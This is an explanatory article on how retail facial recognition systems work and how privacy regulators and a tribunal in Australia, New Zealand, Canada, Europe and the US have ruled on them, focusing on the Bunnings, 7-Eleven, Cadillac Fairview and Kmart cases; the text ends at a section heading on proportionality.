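# What privacy regulators' rulings on retail facial recognition teach about AI accountability

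## How facial recognition works in a shop, and which laws apply

Retail facial recognition is face-matching software used in shops, most often to pick out people whom the retailer has banned or suspects of theft, violence or refund fraud. The software turns the image of a face into numbers and compares them with those for stored faces. Hardware chains, pharmacies, supermarkets and discount department stores have used it since at least 2012, often without telling shoppers plainly. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Europe, Canada and the United States have since investigated many of these systems. Much of the debate about accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns future rules for companies, but these regulators examined how companies had run systems that had already scanned the public, and asked whether they had broken the law.

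### From the camera to the alert

Facial recognition follows much the same basic steps from shop to shop. Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, switched it on at a store in Hamilton, New Zealand, in April 2026 and had it in all its New Zealand stores by July. According to Bunnings' *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the company's explanation for customers, a dedicated camera takes an image of a customer's face as they enter. The software converts the image into a set of numbers called a biometric template, then checks it against a watchlist, the store's database of people it wants to recognise.

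*Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025), by Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, gives the fullest public account of how software turns a picture of a face into numbers. The discount chain's system drew five or six images of each person from the security-camera feed, picked the best one, and in a second or two computed "feature vectors" from it. A feature vector is a list of numbers that, like a map reference, gives the face a position in an abstract space. Developers train the software to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people further apart. The similarity score measures how close two pictures are in that space.

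The Hamilton woman's template probably isn't similar enough to anyone's on the list to count as a match, in which case Bunnings deletes both her image and the template within ten seconds. The system reports a match only when the similarity score is above a threshold, which Bunnings has set at 93%. If her score against someone on the list is higher, the software sends staff an alert. Two trained employees review the alert separately, and a trained store leader confirms it in the shop. All three must agree before anyone acts. If they don't, the company closes the alert and deletes the data within 72 hours.

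Shops must first add people's images to the watchlist, a step called enrolment, and their practices have differed widely. In New Zealand, Bunnings enrols people only for what it calls serious harm, which covers violence, threats, weapons, harassment, high-value theft and organised retail crime. An offender in one North Island store goes on the list for every North Island store for 6 to 24 months, and the company does not enrol anyone under 18. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid enrolled people much more freely, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Employees uploaded screenshots from security cameras and photos from their own phones, and the list grew to tens of thousands of people.

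Staff responses to alerts also vary. Most entries in Rite Aid's database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant going up to the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused. Bunnings' first Australian system, which ran from 2018 to 2021, sent alerts to a small loss-prevention team. The team checked each match by hand, then decided whether to call in a covert security guard, call the police or talk to the store's managers.

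The last step is deletion, and how soon it happens depends on what the retailer is looking for. A shop that only wants to recognise known offenders can delete every other face at once. Bunnings says its first system did so in 4.17 milliseconds. The one it will introduce in Australia from February 2027 will take up to two seconds, according to *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) in the technology magazine Information Age. Kmart had to keep the faces of everybody who came in, because it wanted to know whether a person asking for a refund had been seen entering the shop earlier. When someone reached the returns counter, the software searched a database of all earlier visitors to that store and another, shared by the stores in the programme, of people whom staff suspected of refund fraud.

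### One face against many

A phone with face unlock checks whether the person holding it is the owner, which takes a single comparison. Engineers call this verification. A shopper doesn't claim to be anyone in particular, so the shop's software has to compare her with everyone on its list. This is identification, and it gives the software many more chances to be wrong.

If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f* in any one comparison, the list holds *N* people, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unlisted shopper triggers a false match (an alert that wrongly identifies them as someone on the watchlist) is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is roughly *f* times *N* while that product is small. In an invented example where *f* is one in a million and the list holds 1,000 people, about one shopper in a thousand triggers a false match. A store with 5,000 visitors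 a day would see about five false matches daily. If the retailer lengthened the list to 20,000 people and changed nothing else, it would see about a hundred.

Changing the threshold changes both the number of false matches and the number of listed people the system misses. Scores for pictures of the same person overlap with scores for pictures of different people. A listed man in a cap, under bad light, may score lower against his own photograph than his brother does. If the shop lowers the threshold, it will catch the man more often, but it will also wrongly flag his brother more often. If the lower setting made false matches ten times as frequent in the example above, five a day would become fifty, in return for however many more listed people the system caught. A higher threshold reduces false matches but lets more listed people walk in unnoticed. Regulators call those misses false negatives.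 No setting removes both kinds of error, so someone at the retailer or its supplier has to choose a balance between them, knowingly or not.

Bunnings calls its 93% a "minimum accuracy threshold", which is easy to misread. A similarity score of 93 measures how alike two faces are on the supplier's own scale, not the percentage of alerts that are correct. That percentage also depends on how many listed people enter the store. If two of them visit the example store on a day with five false matches, and the software detects both, five of the seven alerts point at the wrong person. Staff checks can stop most of these false alerts before anyone approaches a customer, but the checks are difficult because the software has already selected faces that look alike.

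Real error rates also vary, which a single *f* doesn't capture. Poor lighting, badly placed cameras and blurry enrolment photos make matching less accurate. Some systems make more errors for some groups of people than for others, which was central to the Rite Aid case.

### Three kinds of law

Australia and New Zealand regulate the scanning through general privacy principles. Australia's Privacy Act treats face images and templates as sensitive information when a company uses them for automated identification. A company may collect such information only if it reasonably needs it and the person consents. Few shops can get consent from everyone who walks in, so retailers have relied on an exception called the permitted general situation. It mainly covers lessening a serious threat to life, health or safety where asking for consent is unreasonable or impracticable, and taking appropriate action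 over suspected unlawful activity. In both cases, the company must believe the collection is necessary, on grounds that would persuade a reasonable person. The scanning must be needed for its purpose, given how well it works and what else the shop could do (necessity in the narrow sense), and its benefit must justify the intrusion on everyone scanned (proportionality). New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 puts less weight on consent and more on whether the collection is necessary for a lawful purpose. New Zealand's regulator has since added the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which came too late to apply to the supermarket trial discussed below.

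The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the governing law in the European Union, and the United Kingdom kept a very similar version after it left. Article 9 forbids the use of special categories of data, including biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent, which has the same practical problem as in Australia. Another is substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it, and a retailer's wish to cut theft does not qualify by itself. The retailer also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest that the shopper's rights do not override. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 includes a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which gives British shops an argument that shops in some other countries lack. Canadian privacy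 law has no equivalent closed list. In British Columbia, for example, a company generally needs consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute for shops, so the FTC used consumer law against Rite Aid. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because this test concerns injury, the FTC built its complaint on the harm that false matches did to Rite Aid's customers. It matters little under the test whether a template is sensitive data, or for how many milliseconds a computer holds it.

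### Who decides, and how far a decision binds

The word "ruling" covers documents with very different legal force. In Australia, the most formal is a determination by the Privacy Commissioner, who sits in the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). She can investigate a company without waiting for a complaint. A determination contains her written findings and declares what the company must do, and a federal court can enforce the declarations.

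A company that disagrees with the Commissioner's determination has 28 days to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can affirm, vary or set it aside. The Tribunal decides the matter afresh, including the facts, and may hear evidence that the Commissioner never had. A company can instead ask a federal court for judicial review, on the narrower ground that the Commissioner got the law wrong or misused her powers. Bunnings went to the Tribunal, which disagreed with the Commissioner on the main point in February 2026. She did not appeal, as she explained in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. The Tribunal's Guidance and Appeals Panel decided the Bunnings case, and other Tribunal members have to take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases, such as Kmart's, which was still under review in July 2026.

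New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued an inquiry report on the facial recognition trial by the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island. An inquiry report contains findings and recommendations, but it does not by itself order a company to do anything or give it permission to continue. To compel a change, the Commissioner can issue a compliance notice, which the company can challenge before the Human Rights Review Tribunal. European data protection authorities have stronger powers. They can ban the processing and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and companies can appeal to the national courts.

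Rite Aid's case ended in a settlement. The FTC filed its complaint in a federal court in Pennsylvania on 19 December 2023, together with an order the company had already agreed to. A judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC, and it binds only Rite Aid. Because the case settled, no judge or jury tested the allegations, and Rite Aid said at the time that "we fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations". The facts in the complaint are therefore the agency's account after an investigation. They carry less weight than a tribunal's findings after a contested hearing, though they are much more detailed than most company disclosures.

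Guidance has the least legal force. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), revised after the Tribunal's decision, sets out how the regulator interprets the Act. For example, the regulator tells shops to immediately delete the templates of people who do not match, and to consider whether footage and a record of the match would be enough without a stored template. A tribunal can interpret the Act differently, but if a retailer ignores the guide, the Commissioner is likely to ask first about the steps it skipped.

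### The cases

The table lists the cases by date of first ruling. 7-Eleven is the only one without a watchlist. Its convenience stores photographed customers with the tablets they used to answer a feedback survey, according to the OAIC's *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)*.

| Retailer | Country | Years of use | Purpose | Regulator | Date of ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
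| Mercadona | Spain | 2020–2021 | Recognising people under court orders to stay away | Spanish Data Protection Agency | July 2021 |
| 7-Eleven | Australia | 2020–2021 | Spotting repeat answers to a customer survey | OAIC | September 2021 |
| Canadian Tire (stores in British Columbia) | Canada | 2018–2021 | Theft prevention and staff safety | British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner | April 2023 |
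| Rite Aid | United States | 2012–2020 | Recognising suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" | FTC | Complaint and settlement December 2023; court order February 2024 |
| Bunnings | Australia | 2018–2021 | Recognising violent, thieving or banned customers | Commissioner, then Tribunal | October 2024; February 2026 |
| Foodstuffs North Island | New Zealand | 2024 (trial) | Recognising repeat offenders | New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner | June 2025 |
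| Kmart | Australia | 2020–2022 | Detecting refund fraud | Commissioner | August 2025 |

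## Whether a scan lasting milliseconds counts, and what shoppers must be told

Bunnings' facial recognition software held each shopper's face for about four milliseconds and deleted it if it matched nobody on the watchlist. When Australia's Privacy Commissioner investigated, the company argued that holding unmatched faces so briefly did not amount to "collecting" information, according to *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*, a summary of the case by the law firm MinterEllison.

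The Privacy Act's rules on consent and notice apply when a company collects personal information. If a scan lasting milliseconds had not counted as collection, those rules would have covered the few hundred people on Bunnings' watchlist and almost none of the other people who walked into about 60 stores.

### Four milliseconds in memory

Under the Act, a company collects personal information only if it gathers it "for inclusion in a record or generally available publication". A record can be a document or an electronic device. Bunnings' software compared faces in random access memory (RAM), which holds the data a computer is currently using and is soon overwritten, and it never saved unmatched faces to a disk. One could reasonably say that those faces never entered a record, just as a security guard who glances at everyone coming through the door and then forgets them hasn't compiled one.

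In her 2024 determination, the Commissioner, Carly Kind, rejected the argument that such a brief scan does not count as collection. Shoppers would not have known that Bunnings was collecting their sensitive information, "even if briefly", she said in the OAIC's announcement of her findings, *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. In February 2026 the Tribunal agreed with her on this point, although it decided that Bunnings had not needed consent. The OAIC's July 2026 guide cites paragraph 59 of the decision, where the Tribunal found that there is no minimum time for collection, and paragraphs 64 and 65, where it found that a company collects an image for inclusion in a record even if the image exists only in the RAM of a computer that the company possesses or controls.

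After hearing expert evidence about the system, the Tribunal found that Bunnings had set out to capture the faces of "as many people as possible" who came in, and that it had collected unmatched faces as well as matched ones, according to law firm Pinsent Masons' analysis, *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. The Tribunal also treated the images as sensitive information because Bunnings gathered them for biometric identification, so the company could not defend the system as ordinary security cameras.

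The comparison with a guard's glance fails because a computer needs an exact copy of the face to compute a biometric template, however soon it discards both. A minimum time would also be hard to set. Bunnings' newer systems can hold unmatched faces for seconds rather than milliseconds, so a one-second limit would bring them under the Act and leave the old system outside it. A retailer could then avoid the rules by buying a faster server. Quick deletion does make theft or reuse of the data less likely, and the Tribunal counted it in Bunnings' favour when it weighed the intrusion against the benefits. It seems right to consider deletion there rather than in deciding whether the Act applies, because a shopper whose face Bunnings deleted had still gone through a check that could have ended with staff removing her from the store.

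### Two earlier cases

Regulators had dealt with similar arguments before. Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping malls, had small cameras behind the glass of the touchscreen maps in its Canadian malls. In 2018 it ran software on them that estimated the age and gender of people in front of the screens, to study who was visiting. The public found out that July, when somebody posted a photo on Reddit of a screen in a Calgary mall displaying code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated together and published their findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

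Cadillac Fairview called its system "Anonymous Video Analytics". It told the commissioners that the software only detected that a face was present, and that it created no images outside a testing period. An engineering professor hired by the company concluded that nobody could trace the stored age and gender estimates back to a customer. But the professor had seen only a letter from the company, two notices from the regulators and parts of the program code.

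The investigators also copied data from one of the maps and from the supplier, Mappedin. They found that the software photographed each face, held the picture for a few milliseconds, and used a face recognition program called FaceNet to turn it into a biometric template. The software then overwrote the pictures, but Mappedin had kept the templates. A decommissioned server held 5,061,324 of them, from an unknown number of people, along with the place, the time and the estimated age and gender. The system had run in 12 malls for two months. Mappedin couldn't tell the investigators why it had stored the data, because the person who wrote the code had left.

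The commissioners concluded that holding a picture in memory for milliseconds was a collection of personal information, and so was computing a template from it. They found no evidence that anyone had tried to identify visitors, but said the templates were suitable for doing so. Cadillac Fairview relied on a court case in which an employer's tape recorder had failed to record its staff and the judges had found no collection. The commissioners replied that Cadillac Fairview's equipment had worked. The company still disagreed when the investigation closed.

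This case supports the Bunnings ruling less than it first appears to. The commissioners did say that a few milliseconds were enough, but five million templates were stored on a server, so they could have found against the company without deciding that point. The Canadian statutes also differ from the Australian one. They cover personal information whether or not it is recorded, so the commissioners didn't have to decide whether computer memory is a record.

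The second case, 7-Eleven, did involve the Australian definition. Between June 2020 and August 2021, the chain had survey tablets in 700 stores. A built-in camera photographed customers when they first touched the screen and again when they finished. The tablet kept each picture for around 20 seconds, then sent it to a server, where it stayed for seven days. The supplier's software computed a facial template and compared it with the others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. 7-Eleven wanted to discard repeat answers, such as those from an employee who posed as a customer and praised the service several times. Customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys by March 2021.

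7-Eleven argued that the pictures and templates weren't personal information, because it did not use them to identify or track anybody, and that its supplier held them all. Angelene Falk, then Privacy Commissioner, rejected both arguments in the OAIC's determination. She reasoned that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a group, and that the software compared templates to do that. She also held 7-Eleven responsible for the data, because the supplier gathered it at the chain's request and for its purposes, under a contract that gave the chain control. Falk found that the tablet was a record even though it held a picture for only 20 seconds, and that computing a template was also a collection, because a company can collect information by creating it.

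She also found that the scanning was not reasonably necessary. 7-Eleven could have asked customers whether they had already answered in the past 20 hours. Its supplier had never told it how many answers the software had thrown out, so 7-Eleven had little idea how big the problem was.

Falk ordered 7-Eleven to destroy the templates and not to repeat the practice. In April 2023 the company reported that cameras in 54 stores had been taking pictures again for about 12 months. The supplier had installed new tablets with an automatic setting that turned the function back on, and the tablets had taken 45,874 pictures before anyone noticed. The OAIC accepted that this was an accident and closed its investigation. The supplier can now disable the function for the whole company at once, and scans every tablet hourly to make sure the function is off.

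### Why a sign at the door is not consent

A shop in Australia needs consent to collect shoppers' face scans unless an exception applies. Consent is valid only if the person is adequately informed beforehand, agrees voluntarily, and has the capacity to understand and communicate their consent. It must also be current and specific.

7-Eleven said that it had put notices at its store entrances. There were three versions, all with a picture of a security camera. One of them also had text telling customers that "by entering the store you consent" to facial recognition cameras capturing and storing their image. Falk went through the elements and found that the signs met few of them:

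- Customers were not adequately informed, because neither the signs nor the privacy policy explained what information 7-Eleven was collecting through the tablets or how it would handle it. A customer could easily have thought that the cameras were there for store security.
- Any consent was neither current nor specific, because nobody asked for it before or during the survey.
- The company's privacy policy undermined voluntariness. It treated anyone who used a 7-Eleven product as agreeing to a long list of uses, with no way to accept some and refuse others.

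She did not need to decide whether individual customers had the capacity to consent. The question is still difficult for shops, because children and people who can't read English walk past the same sign as everyone else.

The company's best point was that nobody had to use the tablet. Falk accepted that, but she did not accept that touching a survey screen showed agreement to a face scan that nothing on or near the tablet mentioned. Implied consent, which a company infers from conduct, requires conduct with a clear meaning. Walking into a hardware shop is even less likely to show consent than answering an optional survey, because people who need paint can refuse the scan only by going without it or buying it elsewhere. The OAIC now says that a sign alone will not generally be enough, and that companies should not generally rely on implied consent for biometric information.

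The Canadian commissioners took the same view of Cadillac Fairview's door stickers, which told visitors that the mall recorded video "for your safety and security" and where to find the privacy policy. The stickers did not mention age and gender estimates. The policy was 5,000 words long, and the sentence about cameras and "demographic information" came about 2,300 words into it. When an investigator asked for a copy at the help desk of the Toronto Eaton Centre, the employee there seemed confused. On a second visit, the employee eventually printed a shorter privacy statement instead.

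For the malls, the commissioners proposed an on-screen message that would appear as soon as the camera detected a face, explain the scan, and let visitors refuse it and still use the map. Cadillac Fairview promised "adequate consent" if it ever restarted the system, but would not commit to asking people to opt in. Such a message is practical on a touchscreen with one person in front of it, but not at a busy shop entrance. The OAIC therefore thinks consent is most likely to work where customers book or join as members before they arrive. Other shops have to rely on an exception to the consent requirement.

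### What the notice has to tell people

A shop that qualifies for an exception to the consent rule doesn't need to ask permission, but it must still tell people what it is doing. Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 3 contains the consent rule and its exceptions, while APP 5 requires a company to take reasonable steps to make people aware of the collection, at or before the time it happens if that is practicable. The exceptions in APP 3 don't apply to APP 5, so Bunnings won on consent before the Tribunal but lost on notice.

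One good reason to keep the duties separate is that a shopper who cannot refuse a scan has even more need to know about it, since she may have to ask for her data, correct a mistake or complain. The Tribunal counted the possibility of a false match in favour of notice, even where the risk is low and staff check every alert. If staff ask a man to leave because he resembles someone on the watchlist, he will struggle to challenge the decision without knowing that software was involved. The OAIC says the shop must notify everyone whose face it captures, including people whose data it deletes immediately, and should consider how to tell people when it adds them to the watchlist.

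Bunnings' early signs mentioned only "video surveillance", and later ones said that this "may include facial recognition". Pinsent Masons explain that the Tribunal found both inadequate because even the later wording did not tell customers how the system worked, what it was for or what might happen to them. A customer reading "may include" couldn't tell whether the store had facial recognition. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* reports that the Commissioner had also found that the signs were sometimes missing. The Tribunal did not accept technical complexity or the layout of the stores as an excuse.

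At a minimum, the OAIC expects a notice to state specifically that facial recognition is in use, where, and for what purpose. A hardware shop might put up a sign at each entrance with wording such as "We use facial recognition here to identify people banned for violence or theft. We scan the face of everyone who enters." The law lists further matters that a company should cover where reasonable:

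- who the company is and how to contact it
- the main consequences for the person if it does not collect the information
- which other organisations usually receive the information, and whether any are overseas
- where the privacy policy explains how to see or correct the data, and how to complain

People are unlikely to read all that on a door, so the OAIC suggests that the sign give the main facts and direct people to staff or a factsheet for the rest. In 7-Eleven's case, Falk said that a notice on or beside the tablet, visible before the camera took its first picture, would have been a practical and cost-effective step.

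APP 1 also requires a company to describe the system in its privacy policy. None of Bunnings' policies at the time mentioned facial recognition, according to Sparke Helmore's legal summary, *Bunnings' use of facial recognition*. The Tribunal also upheld that breach, and a third over the company's governance, including its failure to carry out a formal risk assessment. A general reference to video cameras in the policy isn't enough, and neither is a misleading one, such as 7-Eleven's claim that it collected biometric information for "identity verification" when it was looking for repeat survey answers. Even an accurate policy doesn't replace the notice, because few people look up a shop's policy before they go in.

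From 10 December 2026, Australian companies must also disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The OAIC tells shops to consider whether their facial recognition falls under this rule, for example because it limits people's access to essential goods.

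Kmart failed in similar ways. Kind found that it had not taken reasonable steps to tell people about the scanning in 28 stores. Its privacy policies also left out what kinds of personal information the system collected and how Kmart collected and held it. Kmart had given shoppers some general notice, but a shopper with no refund to claim had little reason to expect a face scan. Its policy now includes some information about facial recognition, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *From cameras to compliance*. Kmart's case also went to the Tribunal, so these findings are less settled than those against Bunnings.

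### Whether a clear sign helps thieves

Shops have a reason to keep their signs vague. If someone banned for violence reads at the door that the shop compares faces with a watchlist, he can pull down his cap, cover his face or send a friend. On this argument, an explicit sign does little for honest shoppers and helps the people the system is meant to catch. The OAIC accepts part of this, and in its guide it tells companies to take account of tactics that offenders commonly use to defeat the software.

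But it also argues that notice can help the shop, because people considering a crime may be put off if they know about the system in advance. It gives no evidence for this, and the size of the effect probably depends on the offender. The argument is fairly convincing for a shop that mainly wants to keep banned people out, since a sign that makes them turn back achieves that. It is less convincing for a shop that hopes to catch organised thieves, who have more to gain from working out how to avoid the cameras. Even then, a sign need only disclose that the system exists and what it is for, so the shop can keep its threshold and the names on its watchlist secret.

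If signs deter people, they make the software harder to evaluate. A shop that puts up cameras and clear signs in the same week, and then sees less theft, can't tell from its own figures how much of the fall is due to the face matching and how much to the signs.

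## Bunnings: why the Commissioner and the Tribunal disagreed

In October 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had needed its shoppers' consent to scan their faces. In February 2026 the Tribunal overturned that finding but upheld her others against the company, including those on notice. The consent finding mattered most to the future of the system. Bunnings could quickly rewrite its signs, but without an exception to the consent requirement it would have had to get permission from everyone who walked in, which both sides agreed was impracticable.

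The Commissioner and the Tribunal came to opposite conclusions about the same system, although both accepted that Bunnings had a real crime problem and asked the same three questions about the software.

### The trial and the case

Bunnings ran the system in Victoria and New South Wales from 6 November 2018 to 30 November 2021. Sources differ on whether it covered 62 or 63 stores. According to Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan*, a law firm's summary of the Tribunal's decision, Bunnings first ran a two-month trial in one store, then used the software in 62 stores it considered high-risk. The OAIC's factsheet, *Bunnings determination*, counts 63, probably because it includes the trial store. The better figure is 62, which the OAIC switched to in July 2026 in *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

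The cameras captured everyone who came in, hundreds of thousands of people according to the OAIC. The watchlist held a few hundred people, according to Pinsent Masons, with pictures from Bunnings' own cameras and from state police. Bunnings enrolled people for actual or threatened violence, organised retail crime, refund fraud or serious theft, according to the law firm Gadens in *Facial recognition technology on trial*. It required only reasonable suspicion, not a conviction.

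The OAIC opened its investigation in July 2022, after the consumer group Choice reported that Bunnings and other retailers were scanning customers. Kind made her determination on 29 October 2024 and published it on 19 November. Bunnings applied to the Tribunal six days later. The Tribunal heard the case in October 2025 and decided it on 4 February 2026 ([2026] ARTA 130).

### What Bunnings had to prove

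Bunnings relied on two of the seven permitted general situations in the Privacy Act. The table lists the elements of each and shows what was in dispute when the case reached the Tribunal.

| Exception | What the company must show | Position before the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | It is unreasonable or impracticable to get people's consent | Agreed |
| Serious threat | There is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety | Agreed |
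| Serious threat | The company reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent the threat | Disputed |
| Unlawful activity | The company has reason to suspect unlawful activity, or serious misconduct, that relates to its functions or activities | Commissioner accepted it |
| Unlawful activity | The company reasonably believes that the collection is necessary for it to take appropriate action | Disputed |

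Another exception covers scanning that a law requires or authorises. In South Australia, for example, venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling, as the OAIC notes in its guide. No such law covered hardware shops, so Bunnings had to make its own case for scanning.

The Tribunal called the suspicion test for unlawful activity a "relatively low bar". A company needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing, but doesn't have to conclude that any took place. Bunnings had plenty of reasons, as Commissioner Kind had accepted in 2024. The remaining dispute was whether the company reasonably believed that scanning everyone was necessary.

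The Commissioner and Bunnings first disagreed about the meaning of "necessary". The Commissioner argued that it meant essential. Bunnings relied on the OAIC's own guidelines to the Act, which define it as "something more than merely helpful, desirable or convenient, but not essential or indispensable". The Tribunal accepted the guidelines' definition, so Bunnings did not have to show that the software was essential.

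The Commissioner and the Tribunal also disagreed about how much the words "reasonably believes" changed the test. The OAIC takes the reasonable-person standard from George v Rockett, a 1990 decision of Australia's High Court about a search warrant. A belief can meet that standard and still be wrong. If someone sees thick smoke coming from a theatre window and calls the fire brigade, their belief that there is a fire is reasonable even if the smoke came from a stage machine.

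To establish what Bunnings believed, the Tribunal looked at evidence from Alexander MacDonald, the company's national investigations and security manager. He had supervised hundreds of investigations into crime and abuse in the stores. He told the Tribunal that threatening situations were "the worst it has ever been", according to the news agency AAP in *Crime entitled Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*. He believed that violence put staff and customers at serious risk and that theft was cutting significantly into profits.

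The Tribunal then had to decide whether that belief was reasonable. It used the three factors from Kind's determination: whether the system was suitable for the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the intrusion was proportionate to the benefit.

### Suitability: which crimes the software had to stop

Kind objected mainly that the software could recognise only people Bunnings had already put on its list. It could do nothing about first-time offenders or repeat offenders the company had not yet identified. In a 2024 article published with her determination, *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, she wrote that the system was relevant to only "a small portion of the security threats" the company faced. She added that facial recognition can often produce false matches and that anyone can defeat it with a face mask or balaclava.

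The Tribunal did not dispute that the software could identify only a fairly small share of offenders, but it disagreed with the Commissioner about which problem the software had to address. Before the Tribunal, the Commissioner argued that the "matter" in the unlawful activity exception was all retail crime in Bunnings' stores. The Tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower definition, which was repeat offending by known offenders. The software left a large gap as a response to all retail crime, but it directly targeted repeat offending.

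The narrower definition has some merit because shops use different measures for different risks. A pharmacy's locked cabinet for its strongest painkillers can work even if people still steal shampoo. But the cabinet barely affects honest customers, whereas Bunnings' software scanned all of them. So it seems fair to judge whether the system worked by its narrow purpose, as long as the small share of crime it addressed is then counted when weighing the benefit against the intrusion.

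Bunnings supported its definition by telling the Tribunal that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its losses from theft each financial year. In a 2024 statement, it had said that the same group of people caused some 70% of incidents. These figures show that crime was concentrated, which makes a watchlist more useful, but not that the few hundred people on this watchlist were the ones in the top 10%.

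The company also had to show that the software found the people it was looking for. Its witnesses described cases in which the system had detected known offenders, and staff considered it highly effective. Sparke Helmore put the number of alerts over the whole period in the "high hundreds". If that means about 800, spread evenly over 62 stores and three years, each store had an alert roughly once every three months. According to InDaily Queensland's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026), Shawn Adams, who manages the Box Hill store in Melbourne, said that staff there faced threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days on average, which works out to 30 to 45 incidents every three months.

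The comparison is rough, because Box Hill may have been worse than other stores and the stores may not all have had the software for the full three years, but it suggests that Kind was right about how little of the daily trouble the system could address. Bunnings answered that the alerts mattered more than their number suggests. Staff who know that a violent thief has just walked in can remove him before he does anything, instead of confronting him later when he is holding a stolen power tool. The Tribunal accepted that early removal had reduced the number of violent incidents compared with confronting people afterwards, and it counted staff feeling safer as a benefit. Bunnings had said in 2024 that one in five recorded thefts in its stores involved verbal or physical abuse of staff, which makes it plausible that fewer confrontations would mean less violence.

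The company's before-and-after claims were weaker evidence. It said that stores with the software had a clear reduction in incidents compared with other stores, and a significant fall in theft. But Bunnings had chosen those stores because they were high-risk. Stores picked during an unusually bad period tend to improve somewhat whatever the company does, and the other stores were not in a bad period. The trial also ran through 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic changed how people shopped and many customers wore masks. A stronger test would have started with equally troubled stores and chosen at random which ones got the software.

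Commissioner Kind had worried that a false match could get a shopper thrown out or reported to the police. Bunnings acknowledged that the system had made mistakes, but the Tribunal found that having a person check each alert adequately reduced the risk of acting on one. The OAIC's case study of the decision mentions these checks but gives no false match rate, so it doesn't show how many false matches reviewers had to catch or how often they accepted one.

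The Tribunal concluded that the software, used alongside the company's other security measures, was "effective and suitable to identify known offenders". *Bunnings v OAIC*, a commentary on the decision by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that Kind had concentrated too much on unusual cases such as balaclavas, and too little on evidence that the system had prevented repeat offending. The criticism is fair about masks, since a measure that some people can evade may still stop others. But it doesn't answer her point about first-time offenders, whom the software could not have recognised even without masks.

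### Alternatives: why guards and ordinary cameras were not enough

In her determination, Kind noted that Bunnings already used guards, staff training, security cameras, notices banning people from its stores, and cooperation with the police. She thought the company had several less intrusive ways to deal with crime. By using facial recognition, she said, Bunnings had chosen "the most intrusive option" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Australia in-store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act*, 2024).

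Bunnings said it had tried those measures and they didn't solve this problem. It banned people who posed a serious threat or had stolen more than a set amount of goods, but a ban only works if somebody recognises the banned person. The company said this was virtually impossible with thousands of visitors a day. It also circulated security alerts with offenders' pictures so that staff and covert guards could look out for them. A guard might remember ten of those faces, but remembering a few hundred while also watching several entrances is much harder.

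Security experts gave evidence for both sides and wrote a joint report. They agreed that, given the incidents in its stores, it had been reasonable for Bunnings to explore new security controls aimed at repeat offenders. This agreement did not extend to scanning every shopper. The more important expert evidence was that recognition by staff, people monitoring cameras, covert and uniformed guards, and anti-theft devices were all less effective than facial recognition at picking out known offenders. Some of the experts thought these measures could complement facial recognition but not replace it.

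According to the OAIC's case study, the Tribunal found that no method less intrusive on shoppers' privacy would have dealt with repeat offenders equally well. It said the software was effective because it could examine the face of nearly every person who came in. This is true, but the reasoning comes close to deciding the question in advance. If the aim is to recognise a few hundred people among thousands of strangers, only a system that examines thousands of strangers will do it well. If the aim had been to make the stores safer, more guards at the entrances and better training would have been real alternatives, even if they never recognised anybody. The narrow definition of the problem therefore helped Bunnings on the question of alternatives as well as on suitability.

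The OAIC seems to have noticed the difficulty. In its July 2026 guide, it tells companies to ask whether a less intrusive method could work in practice towards the same end, rather than whether it would be equally effective or achieve exactly the same result. The guide lists the usual security measures and adds workplace protection orders, which employers in some places can obtain from a court to keep a known offender away. These orders are a sensible suggestion, although staff still have to recognise the person when they arrive.

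Much of the Tribunal's reasoning rested on the layout of Bunnings' stores and the products they sell. The stores are very large, with several entrances and exits, and customers can drive vehicles into them. An offender can also pick up an axe, a screwdriver or a drill from a shelf. The Tribunal called this security environment "significantly different from that of most other retailers". The layout makes guards and human lookouts less effective because nobody can watch every entrance, and the tools raise the likely harm if a violent person gets past a guard.

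### Proportionality: a brief intrusion on a very large number of people

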